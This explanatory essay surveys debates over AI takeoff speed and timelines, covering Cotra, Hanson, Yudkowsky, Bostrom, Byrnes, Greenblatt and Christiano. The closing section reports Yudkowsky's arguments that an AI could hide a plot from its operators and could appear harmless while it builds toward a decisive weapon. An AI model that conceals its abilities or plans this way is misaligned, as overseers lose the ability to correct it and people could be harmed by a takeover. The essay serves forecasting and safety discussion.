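# Sudden insight or gradual progress: how the probability of an AI takeoff is spread over the coming decades

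## When powerful AI arrives and how suddenly: two separate questions

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. Someone might give a 30% chance by 2035, 60% by 2060 and 80% by 2100, and leave the rest for later dates or never. People often argue about the date and the speed at once, and they misunderstand each other when they treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

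The answers to both questions depend on which level of AI is meant. Transformative AI is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not want), or that would at least double the pace of science and technology. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser and more common term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two mostly mean a mild version of it. The takeoffs they predict look longer because they start counting from an earlier stage.

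### Four combinations of date and speed

Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Cotra keeps this date fixed and varies only what happens afterwards. On the classic fast view, the change is sudden as well as soon, because AI has by then also taken over AI research, and a feedback loop produces vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, but then inventions that would have taken humans centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days.

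If the date is still 2028 but the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical side of making AI, the acceleration has to wait for that. Powerful AI still arrives soon, but the change is gradual, and the world is transformed beyond recognition over a matter of years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger go further and expect no takeoff at all, believing that AI that automates science would make research modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down.

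Powerful AI could arrive both late and suddenly, for example through whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the original does. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post that maps the assumptions behind this debate, lists it as a likely example of a technology with "missing gears", since an emulation that is 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the abilities. If the last missing piece were added in 2075, after decades with few visible results, the change could still be abrupt.

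The fourth combination, late and gradual, is also easy to picture. The same post describes a sceptic who expects no jump and no runaway growth, only an economy that takes years or longer to double. If that sceptic also expected powerful AI to arrive in 2080, they would hold this view.

The two answers are related. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect it to start later, plausibly because whatever slows progress after the milestone slows it before as well. But a slower takeoff can also point to an earlier date, because AI that helps with research long before it reaches human level gets there sooner than AI that contributes nothing until the last step. So a forecaster who learns the speed should shift the expected date somewhat, but the speed alone doesn't determine it.

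### Steep progress and sudden jumps

"Fast" and "discontinuous" also mean different things. A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend equal to many years of ordinary progress. Progress can be very fast without one. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the researcher Tom Davidson's takeoff model, compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no spot on its face is much higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that.

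A smooth curve can become very steep. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles in one year, then again in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The tenth doubling takes about 17 hours, and all ten fit within two years. Yet progress at each moment is only a little faster than it was the moment before.

The opposite case, a discontinuity with no lasting acceleration, is also possible. A single discovery could produce ten years of ordinary progress in a week, after which progress would return to its old pace.

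Whether a steep stretch counts as a jump depends partly on the trend an observer already expected. Someone who had assumed a constant doubling time of one year would call the last month of the curve above a jump, while someone who had noticed the doubling times shrinking would call it a continuation of the trend.

### Density, cumulative probability and hazard rate

Three terms describe how probability spreads over the years, and a household boiler can illustrate them. Suppose an old boiler has a 10% chance of failing in any year that it is still working. That 10% is its hazard rate, the chance that an event happens this year given that it has not happened yet.

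The probability density for a given year is the chance, as seen from today, that the boiler fails in that year. For the first year it is 10%. The boiler can fail in the second year only if it survives the first, so the density for the second year is 90% of 10%, or 9%. For the third year it is 8.1%. The cumulative probability is the sum of these densities up to the end of a given year, which is the chance that the boiler has failed by then. It is 10% after one year, 19% after two and 27.1% after three.

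A second boiler wears out. Its hazard rate is 2% in the first year and rises by two percentage points every year.

| Year | Steady boiler: hazard | Density | Cumulative | Ageing boiler: hazard | Density | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 8.1% | 27.1% | 6% | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 6.6% | 41.0% | 10% | 8.1% | 26.8% |
| 7 | 10% | 5.3% | 52.2% | 14% | 9.0% | 44.6% |
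| 10 | 10% | 3.9% | 65.1% | 20% | 7.6% | 69.5% |

The steady boiler is no safer in its tenth year than in its first. Its density for year ten is low only because it has probably failed before then. The ageing boiler's density peaks in year seven and then falls, even though its hazard keeps rising. Likewise, a forecaster can think powerful AI is less likely to arrive in 2070 than in 2035 without thinking that a breakthrough gets harder with time.

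The numbers also change as the years pass. At the start, the steady boiler's owner would have put the chance of it failing in year six at 5.9%. If it is still running after five years, that chance is 10%, as it was for the first year. None of these figures shows how the boiler will fail, because one that bursts and one that leaks for months can have the same yearly chances of failure.

### How the dispute developed

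The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for a sudden takeoff in 1965, before most of the technology existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

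Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timeline but doesn't affect his argument about speed. That argument is incomplete because, although Good showed that a better designer could make further improvements, he did not show how large each improvement would be or how much harder the next one would be to find.

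The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that gap in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a fast, local rise in ability, in which one AI would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours and soon produce technology that humans would need decades to develop.

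Much of Yudkowsky's case rested on recursion. If an AI improves a method for storing memories and uses that method itself, it becomes better at making further improvements. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which produces exponential growth, instead of spending it and collecting the same sum each year. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts from the debate, he argued that a chain of such loops should either stall or accelerate sharply, and that the exact balance needed for a gentle takeoff was unlikely. A commenter objected that the growth rate m in the equation for reinvestment, dy/dt = my, can take any value, so no line separates fast from slow. Elsewhere in the comments, Yudkowsky argued that human timescales are a narrow band and that an AI would probably develop faster or slower than that. The objection still has some force, because nobody can calculate a speed from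 the equation without first estimating m.

Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built tools to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having become radically more productive. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a later post he compared minds to cities, which work well because people get a great many details right, and which no grand theory could suddenly make vastly better.

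Hanson estimated that an AI's capacity would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, for it to go from unimportant to able to take over the world within a week. Yudkowsky disagreed with this picture. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. He added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

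They disagreed about more than speed. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* credits Hanson with expecting an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, which is extremely fast by any historical standard. He doubted that a single project would get there alone. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI software. Their main disagreement, which the 2008 exchange did not resolve, was over how much of intelligence comes from a few large insights and how much from many small ones.

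The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a common vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He proposed that

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where I is the intelligence of a system, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving it) and R is recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). If both O and R stay constant, intelligence grows in a straight line. If the system does its own research, so that O grows in proportion to I while R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R rises in proportion to I as well, the two effects cancel and the straight line returns. If R falls as I rises, growth is faster than exponential.

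The crossover, in Bostrom's terms, is the point at which a system contributes most of its own improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, shows how far an ordinary company is from it. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast, which is a feedback loop far too weak to notice.

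Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low near human level, for example because a machine that could read would quickly absorb the internet, or because one key insight might come after everything else was in place. A commenter on the guide replied that developers would probably have used up easy gains, such as reading, before reaching human level. The commenter added that such late key insights seem rare on a large scale, and that nothing ties them to intelligence in particular. Other readers asked why the relation should be a quotient and what units would be used to measure I. Without units, the formula can't settle these disagreements, though it can still help sort them.

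Forecasters also use "slow" and "fast" to mean different things. *Superintelligence 6* notes that Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. Many people now call a three-year takeoff slow, although Bostrom would have called it moderate. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued for a slow takeoff on the ground that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version.

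Large language models have since changed what people argue about. Cotra recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or perhaps as close as 20 years. Now even people who are relatively sceptical of extinction risk often say AGI is five or ten years away, or already here. Cotra believes the remaining disagreement is mostly about takeoff, with some expecting AGI to add half a percentage point to economic growth and others expecting something closer to the arrival of an alien species.

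There are four competing views of what comes next. Some people expect a sudden jump once someone finds a missing insight. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes such a scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. Others agree with Christiano and expect weaker versions to come first and progress to stay continuous, however steep it becomes. A third group expects AI research to accelerate without any single breakthrough, as AI does more and more of the work. Finally, some forecasters spread their probability over many decades because they doubt that anyone knows how much is still missing.

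## The view that one missing insight will bring a sudden jump

Some researchers think that today's AI lacks a central idea, and that whoever finds it could go from an unremarkable program to superintelligence within about two years. Yudkowsky has long defended a version of this view. Its fullest recent defence comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. Byrnes doesn't think large language models will lead to superintelligence. When he published *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025, he guessed that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance expected them to lead there smoothly.

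Byrnes calls the missing idea a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks it would let a single AI design learn any job the way people do. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without anyone running a research project first. He expects the same of future AI, so he thinks even forecasts in which AI automates all research are too conservative.

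### The brain as proof that the algorithm exists

Byrnes points out that humans founded companies, invented science and went to the moon without a smarter being assigning them tasks. By his standard, an AI would match that if it could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human involved, which no AI could do in 2025. Some algorithm can do such things, because human brains do them. If language models can't, he reasons, they must be the wrong kind of algorithm.

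Byrnes thinks the right kind of algorithm is in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex has roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience. Vision, language, movement and reasoning would then all come from that algorithm. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but they contradict each other, and the simulations that support some of them are greatly simplified. A complete and correct theory would let a programmer write software that did what the cortex does. Nobody can write such software yet, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

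He thinks it is fairly simple because the plan for the whole brain has to fit in human DNA. A commenter on his essay estimated that the part that codes for the brain is about a megabyte, while the source code for the systems that run modern language models is probably more than a gigabyte. The commenter doubted that this makes the algorithm easy to find, because a short text that nobody can read may still take a long time to decipher. A megabyte also has room for many separate ideas, so the genome limits the size of the design but doesn't show that it rests on one insight.

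Other readers doubted that anything so important is missing. One noted that several rivals of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, perform only about as well. This suggests that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the bottleneck might lie in the whole approach, which would fit Byrnes's view. A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly what transformers do and that language models lack counterparts to the deeper regions. If that is right, the missing piece would be added to existing models, and would be more likely to speed up the current trend than to replace it.

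An older objection is that with so much money at stake, someone would already have found a far better method if there were one. Byrnes concedes that late and valuable breakthroughs are rare in the history of technology, though he counts wheels on suitcases as one. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove or disprove despite a million-dollar prize. His most telling example is the study of cause and effect, where researchers remained confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These cases show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, but not how likely it is that AI researchers are missing one. For that, Byrnes relies on evidence from the brain.

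### What human evolution shows

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the evidence people usually give for a jump. In a geologically short time, apes no more capable than chimpanzees evolved into a species with language, art and science that came to dominate the planet. If a small biological change could do that, a small change to an algorithm might have a similar effect.

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks size explains little of the difference in intelligence. Natural selection can enlarge organs quickly, so if a scaled-up ape brain were enough, the evolution from *Australopithecus* to modern humans would probably have taken much less time. He infers that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms.

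Yudkowsky also found no sign that intelligence became harder to improve as it rose. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this comparison is very simplified and hard to quantify. But evolution worked through random changes, without foresight, so he expects researchers, who can plan ahead, to do better. He sees plenty of room above the human level, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He knows of no reason for progress to become much harder just past that level.

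Taken alone, this record suggests steady gains under steady selection pressure rather than a jump. Yudkowsky's argument for a jump adds recursion, in which the AI's own intelligence replaces natural selection as the process that improves it.

In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, Christiano answers that natural selection among chimpanzees doesn't mainly reward making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made chimps much better at these things may have been available, but they would have been of little use in a chimp's life. AI companies look for usefulness directly, so Christiano expects them to find early the simple changes that make AI much more useful, and usefulness to rise steadily.

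A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)?* accepted that the simple changes probably existed, but thought the main question was whether human designers would overlook them. Christiano's argument removes much of the support for a jump that evolution seemed to provide, but it doesn't settle whether designers would miss such a change. Companies can only choose among designs that somebody has thought of, and Byrnes claims that nobody has thought of the missing one.

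In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the related argument that training will create a process inside the AI that gains abilities much faster than training can add them, just as human learning outran the evolution that produced it. Byrnes's case doesn't depend on that comparison, because he expects researchers to write the new learning algorithm themselves.

The way the brain evolved may be evidence against a single missing insight. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations that each helped on their own. If there were 20, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre or very expensive AGI, and then need years to find the rest. The commenter acknowledged that one of the 20 could still provide most of the value. Someone else compared the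 researchers to people copying a modern steam engine part by part. Their copy may not run until the last part is in place, even though all the cruder engines that led to the modern one ran.

### Why there might be little warning

Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, but he thinks hardly anyone would notice the bad versions, because the two kinds of AI learn differently.

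A language model learns mostly by imitation. In training it predicts the next word of a huge amount of human text, and in use it outputs what it predicts. Imitation quickly gives it impressive abilities, but Byrnes thinks it can't take the model far beyond what humans already know. People learn from each other differently. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means, and doesn't start repeating it whenever the same situation comes up. Children even create a grammatical language if they grow up without one, as they did with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

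An AI that learned like this would have to learn everything from scratch while competing for attention with language models that can already do a lot. Few people would see it as a path to AGI until it could use language and do intellectual work that language models can't. Byrnes believes that anything that could stop such a system from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from reaching that point, so almost all the work would be done by the time anyone was impressed.

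He therefore estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" AI to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads the scenario forecast *AI 2027* as implying millions. Thirty person-years is fifteen researchers working for two years. In calendar time, he estimates zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both thresholds, perhaps within the same week.

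He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. In practice, he thinks researchers would use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²².

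This figure is the least supported part of Byrnes's case. He bases it on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he defends it elsewhere. A commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $200,000 in 2025. Byrnes's algorithm would have to reach adult level with a fifteenth of that computation. Another reader objected that counting arithmetic operations overrates graphics cards, since a brain also depends on vast numbers of connections that a card can't imitate efficiently.

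Cheap training would also remove product releases as a source of warning. AI companies now release products partly because they need revenue to pay for computing power, but a team training on ten chips wouldn't need that revenue. Byrnes expects its engineers to work on making the next version much better rather than preparing the current one for customers. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive before anyone has deployed the new kind of AI, in a world not very different from today's.

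### A jump without self-improvement

Yudkowsky's version of the jump depends on AI improving itself, and he explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output took as long as two minutes to double only because a small share of the neutrons arrived with a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

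For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. An AI that must wait for new chip factories is like the reactor with delayed neutrons, while one that can gain a lot by rewriting its own software has no such delay. Yudkowsky suggests a basic breakthrough by researchers could start the process. He also lists two other possible causes, a population of self-modifying programs and an unprecedented amount of computing power, so the jump he describes doesn't strictly require a new insight.

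The jump Byrnes expects requires a missing insight, but it doesn't require AIs to speed up AI research. In Bostrom's formula, progress equals effort divided by resistance. People who expect language models to take off quickly mostly assume that resistance is high and rising, but that AIs doing research will make effort grow even faster. Byrnes thinks resistance will be low once researchers have the right method, at least from the first impressive results up to superintelligence, so ordinary effort by a small team would be enough.

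The gains after human level would come from steps that need little new research. Developers could give the AI more neurons than a brain has and run it faster. They could also copy it and let the copies share what they learn, or make it more curious and less interested in status than people are. Byrnes would count a million cooperating copies running at a hundred times human speed as superintelligence, even if none of them had improved the design. He also expects AI to become excellent at AI research along the way, but by then the critical part would be over, and self-improvement would only speed up the final part.

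This argument depends on his hardware estimate. Enough chips already exist to run a million copies of a human-level AI if each copy needs only one chip. But if each copy needs a large cluster, running a million would take years of further chip production, and progress would be gradual rather than sudden.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote the most detailed objection in the comments under Byrnes's essay. He argues that even a method very different from language models would probably arrive gradually. He doesn't defend the idea that language models will reach superintelligence unaided.

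Greenblatt writes that before anyone has the complete method, someone will have a weaker version of it. Developers could combine that version with language models, and it would then become part of the existing trend, perhaps speeding it up. It would also first become useful on very large computers, because more computing power can make up for an early version's inefficiency. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

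He doesn't think a simple core would make the work quick, either. He says a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to the current systems still took many years of research. To him, the brain looks more complicated than a language model.

Byrnes disputed that the two methods would mix well. He argued that installing a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever she heard Bob say would get in the way of her understanding. He expects a hybrid that relies on imitation to be no better than a language model, and his claim of little warning only covers systems that are better. Greenblatt replied that language models don't merely repeat, since training on random code improves them in many other settings. He added that people learn from human examples too, and an AI could learn from far more of them. His argument depends on whether developers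 can find any way to make human data useful to the new method, and he thinks they would, because it would bring results sooner.

Byrnes also compared language models to older Go programs, which were decent but were overtaken by the new approach of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best players. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports his own view. It suggests that language models will first automate a substantial share of human work, and that a new method will then surpass the best humans over a year or two, with vast computing resources rather than a small team in a basement.

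In a second comment, Greenblatt quantified his doubts, giving about a 3% chance to the scenario in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. But he gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI fully automates AI research, and about 20% to such a jump at any point before extreme superintelligence. He thought his colleagues in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility. If AGI comes before 2035, he put the chance that language models were the key method at about 65%, leaving about a third for other methods.

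The two therefore disagree less about whether a large jump is possible than about how small a team could produce it and how little warning there could be. Greenblatt thinks the huge investment in AI is evidence against Byrnes's view, because people who expected gradual progress predicted it, while people who expected a sudden takeoff made almost no prediction about it. He considers this modest evidence and would shift the odds by a factor of about two.

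### AlphaZero and the missing bottleneck

Byrnes's main analogy for the last stage is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. He says it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human. He expects an AI that reaches human understanding from scratch to keep improving past that level in the same way.

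Greenblatt answered with figures from AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that played only Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best, a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for a little less than three times the computation. A standard deviation measures how widely players differ, and someone two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of them. Measurements within a single run can exaggerate the speed of improvement, so Greenblatt settled on an estimate of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation.

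A skilled human might be 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. Greenblatt judged that going from the first level to the second takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. He also noted that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. Developers had used human games and rules of thumb to build systems not much worse than people, so in practice there was plenty of warning.

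For AI in general, Greenblatt (2025) expects slower returns. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. GPT-4, for example, did about one standard deviation better on exams than GPT-3.5, with 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He also considers the link between brain size and IQ in humans, which suggests a gain of anywhere from 2 to 6 standard deviations. The table divides the climb of 5.5 standard deviations by each of these rates. Its last column uses his estimate that effective compute now grows about 15-fold a year.

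| Gain per tenfold increase | Basis | Effective compute needed for the climb | Time at 15-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | Greenblatt's estimate for AI | about 38,000 times | 3.9 years |
| 2 | Go, low estimate | about 560 times | 2.3 years |
| 4 | Go, high estimate | about 24 times | 1.2 years |
| 6 | Brain size and IQ, high estimate | about 8 times | 9 months |

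The last row matters because Byrnes predicts a brain-like AI. Greenblatt gives the brain-size evidence little weight, but he can imagine AGI bringing returns of 4 to 6 standard deviations, in which case AI would pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks.

The starting point matters as much as the rate, so the table isn't enough to settle the dispute. If Byrnes is right that ten chips can train a human-level AI in two weeks, 300 times as much computation means using 3,000 chips for two weeks, which a large company could get without building anything new. If the first human-level system already fills the largest data centres, a 300-fold increase takes years.

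Byrnes argues that progress will be slow only if some weakness in AI is hard to fix. Christiano's followers can argue that developers will have used up any one easy source of improvement, such as speed or copying, before human level to make up for some other weakness. Byrnes replies that they can't argue this for every source. The hard-to-fix weakness would have to let the AI do impressive things while keeping it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he couldn't think what it would be.

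Greenblatt's candidate is efficiency, because an early system might match top human experts only by using a thousand times the computation a human brain uses in a lifetime. Closing that gap would take a lot of algorithmic work. The commenter who imagined 20 separate innovations proposed that finding them would be the bottleneck. Byrnes had already argued in the essay that once the broad outline is clear, researchers could look up whatever they still lacked in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have published on the details of the brain. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely.

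Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that, apart from the transformer and its optimized settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm of language models had raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. If so, researchers approach the limit of a method quickly, and the period of efficiency work would be shorter than Greenblatt expects. Byrnes added that a brain-like method would depend less on training data and that its small training runs would allow faster experiments. But he called the comparison with language models weak evidence and noted that he had no experience training them.

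### When the insight might come

Byrnes says the new method will "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, which from mid-2025 means between 2030 and 2050. He doesn't rule out earlier or later dates. To people who find this too soon, he points out that language models went from nonexistent in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He adds that the next method would not need huge data centres, and that training a new generation of experts would take less time. He thinks arrival in under five years is unlikely given the current state of research, but says that nobody knows.

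One commenter saw no reason to expect a breakthrough within a decade if language models fall short, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another replied that experiments using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime have only recently become affordable, and that their cost should fall from about $200,000 to $30,000 in five years. Cheaper computing lets more people test ideas, though it doesn't help them choose which ideas to test. The second commenter still put the chance of AGI within ten years at only about 20% if current progress stalls.

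Eight months after the essay, Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he no longer says language models will "plateau". He dropped the word because it implies that they will stop improving in every respect, and even chess programs still get better at chess. He also admitted that the abilities of recent models would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. But he still thinks they have shortcomings that will never go away.

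The main limitation of language models, in his view, is that they can't keep building new ideas on other new ideas. He imagines millions of them in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and the world economy, and he doubts the models would do anything similar. A model can hold a new concept in its working text for a while, but its lasting knowledge is in its weights, the internal numbers set by training. He doesn't think language models can keep updating their weights with sound new knowledge indefinitely.

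Shapira replied that few people invent a new science either, and that AI could transform the economy without inventing one. Byrnes guessed that AI wasn't on course to take over 80% of salaried jobs within a few years, but said he hadn't thought about it enough to have an opinion. He accepted that language models can solve practically any new Olympiad mathematics problem. He attributed this to the tens of thousands of published problems and solutions they have learned from.

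Developers now also train language models by reinforcement, rewarding them when they reach a correct answer. Byrnes thinks this adds little to what they learn by imitation. He cited a study in which models without this training usually found the same answers when given a thousand tries. Picking one option out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, and he estimates that imitation supplies hundreds or thousands. He was unsure how far to trust such studies from outside the leading companies.

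Byrnes still expects the new kind of AI to go from almost unknown to superintelligent within a year or two, with or without self-improvement. Shapira compared language models to aeroplanes and the next kind of AI to rockets. Byrnes added that a heat shield for rockets doesn't improve aeroplanes, so people who care about aeroplanes will ignore it. He thinks AI researchers likewise dismiss work on new learning methods because it doesn't improve language models. An uneventful year would therefore be only weak evidence that the jump is far away, since the last year before it could look just as uneventful.

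## The view that weaker versions come first and progress stays continuous

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, expects the world to have changed a great deal by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still be good enough to transform the economy and the military balance. He guessed that AI able to push world economic growth to around 50% a year would come years before AI able to push it to 100%.

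Christiano imagines superintelligence arriving in a world that is already in upheaval, while people who expect a sudden jump imagine a world that looks ordinary until one project pulls ahead.

### Why large, cheap gains should be rare

Christiano's reasoning is economic. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised $5 billion to train an AI that would transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for six months. If investors can see that opportunity, the weaker AI comes first. The same reasoning applies to the even weaker AIs before it.

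This view also applies to insights, so Christiano expects companies to find the simple, valuable changes early. Researchers will keep having new ideas, but each should improve only modestly on what the best systems can already do.

On this view, jumps happen mostly in neglected fields. Christiano thought AlphaGo jumped ahead by a few years of ordinary progress because computer Go had been the work of individual programmers until a large laboratory took it up. He expected trillions of dollars to flow into AI, which would leave fewer chances for such jumps. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because researchers would not have had time to find the easy gains. He also thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

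The weak point of this view is its assumption that researchers are looking in the right places. Byrnes denies this, claiming that nearly everyone is working on the wrong kind of algorithm.

### A test based on world output

Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of the debate. That is growth of roughly 3% a year, compared with 19% a year for a doubling in four years and 100% for a doubling in one.

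The prediction fails if output doubles within a year and no four-year doubling has finished before that year begins. If growth never becomes that fast, the prediction is never tested.

Suppose that successive doublings of output take eight years, four, two and one. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts, so Christiano's prediction is right. If the doublings instead take 25 years, five and one, growth still accelerates continuously, but no four-year period before the last doubling contains a full doubling, so his prediction is wrong. The test therefore measures how steeply growth rises. A continuous takeoff can fail it, and a discontinuous one can pass if the jump follows several years of 20% growth.

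Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were about as confident as he was, giving his four-year doubling a 69% chance of coming first.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point in an online chat, where Christiano later joined him. Yudkowsky accepted that a weaker version always comes first in some sense. The first nuclear reactor, for example, could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. But he denied that a design with 95% of the parts must have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Similarly, an AI that can hide only 95% of a plot from its operators has reason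 to behave well, but one that can hide all of it may go ahead.

Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper about it in a minor journal. It transforms society when it goes from 66 to 200, although it has improved at the same rate all along.

Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would raise world output much. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay before people receive it comes from regulators, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He thought AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. A deceptive AI could also hide its progress. If its IQ were 200 and doubling every six months, and it needed 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best plan would be to look harmless for a year.

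If Yudkowsky is right about regulation or deception, progress could be continuous inside the laboratories and still fail Christiano's test. These replies are stronger objections to using world output as a measure than to the claim that progress is continuous.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that the economic reasoning requires investors to know which research matters and to fund it promptly. He thought technology had seldom developed that way. The Wright brothers received almost none of the money that people were spending on ways to travel. When about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of that size was attempting anything similar. Even with a trillion dollars going into AI, the decisive prototype could be an odd project that hardly anyone had funded.

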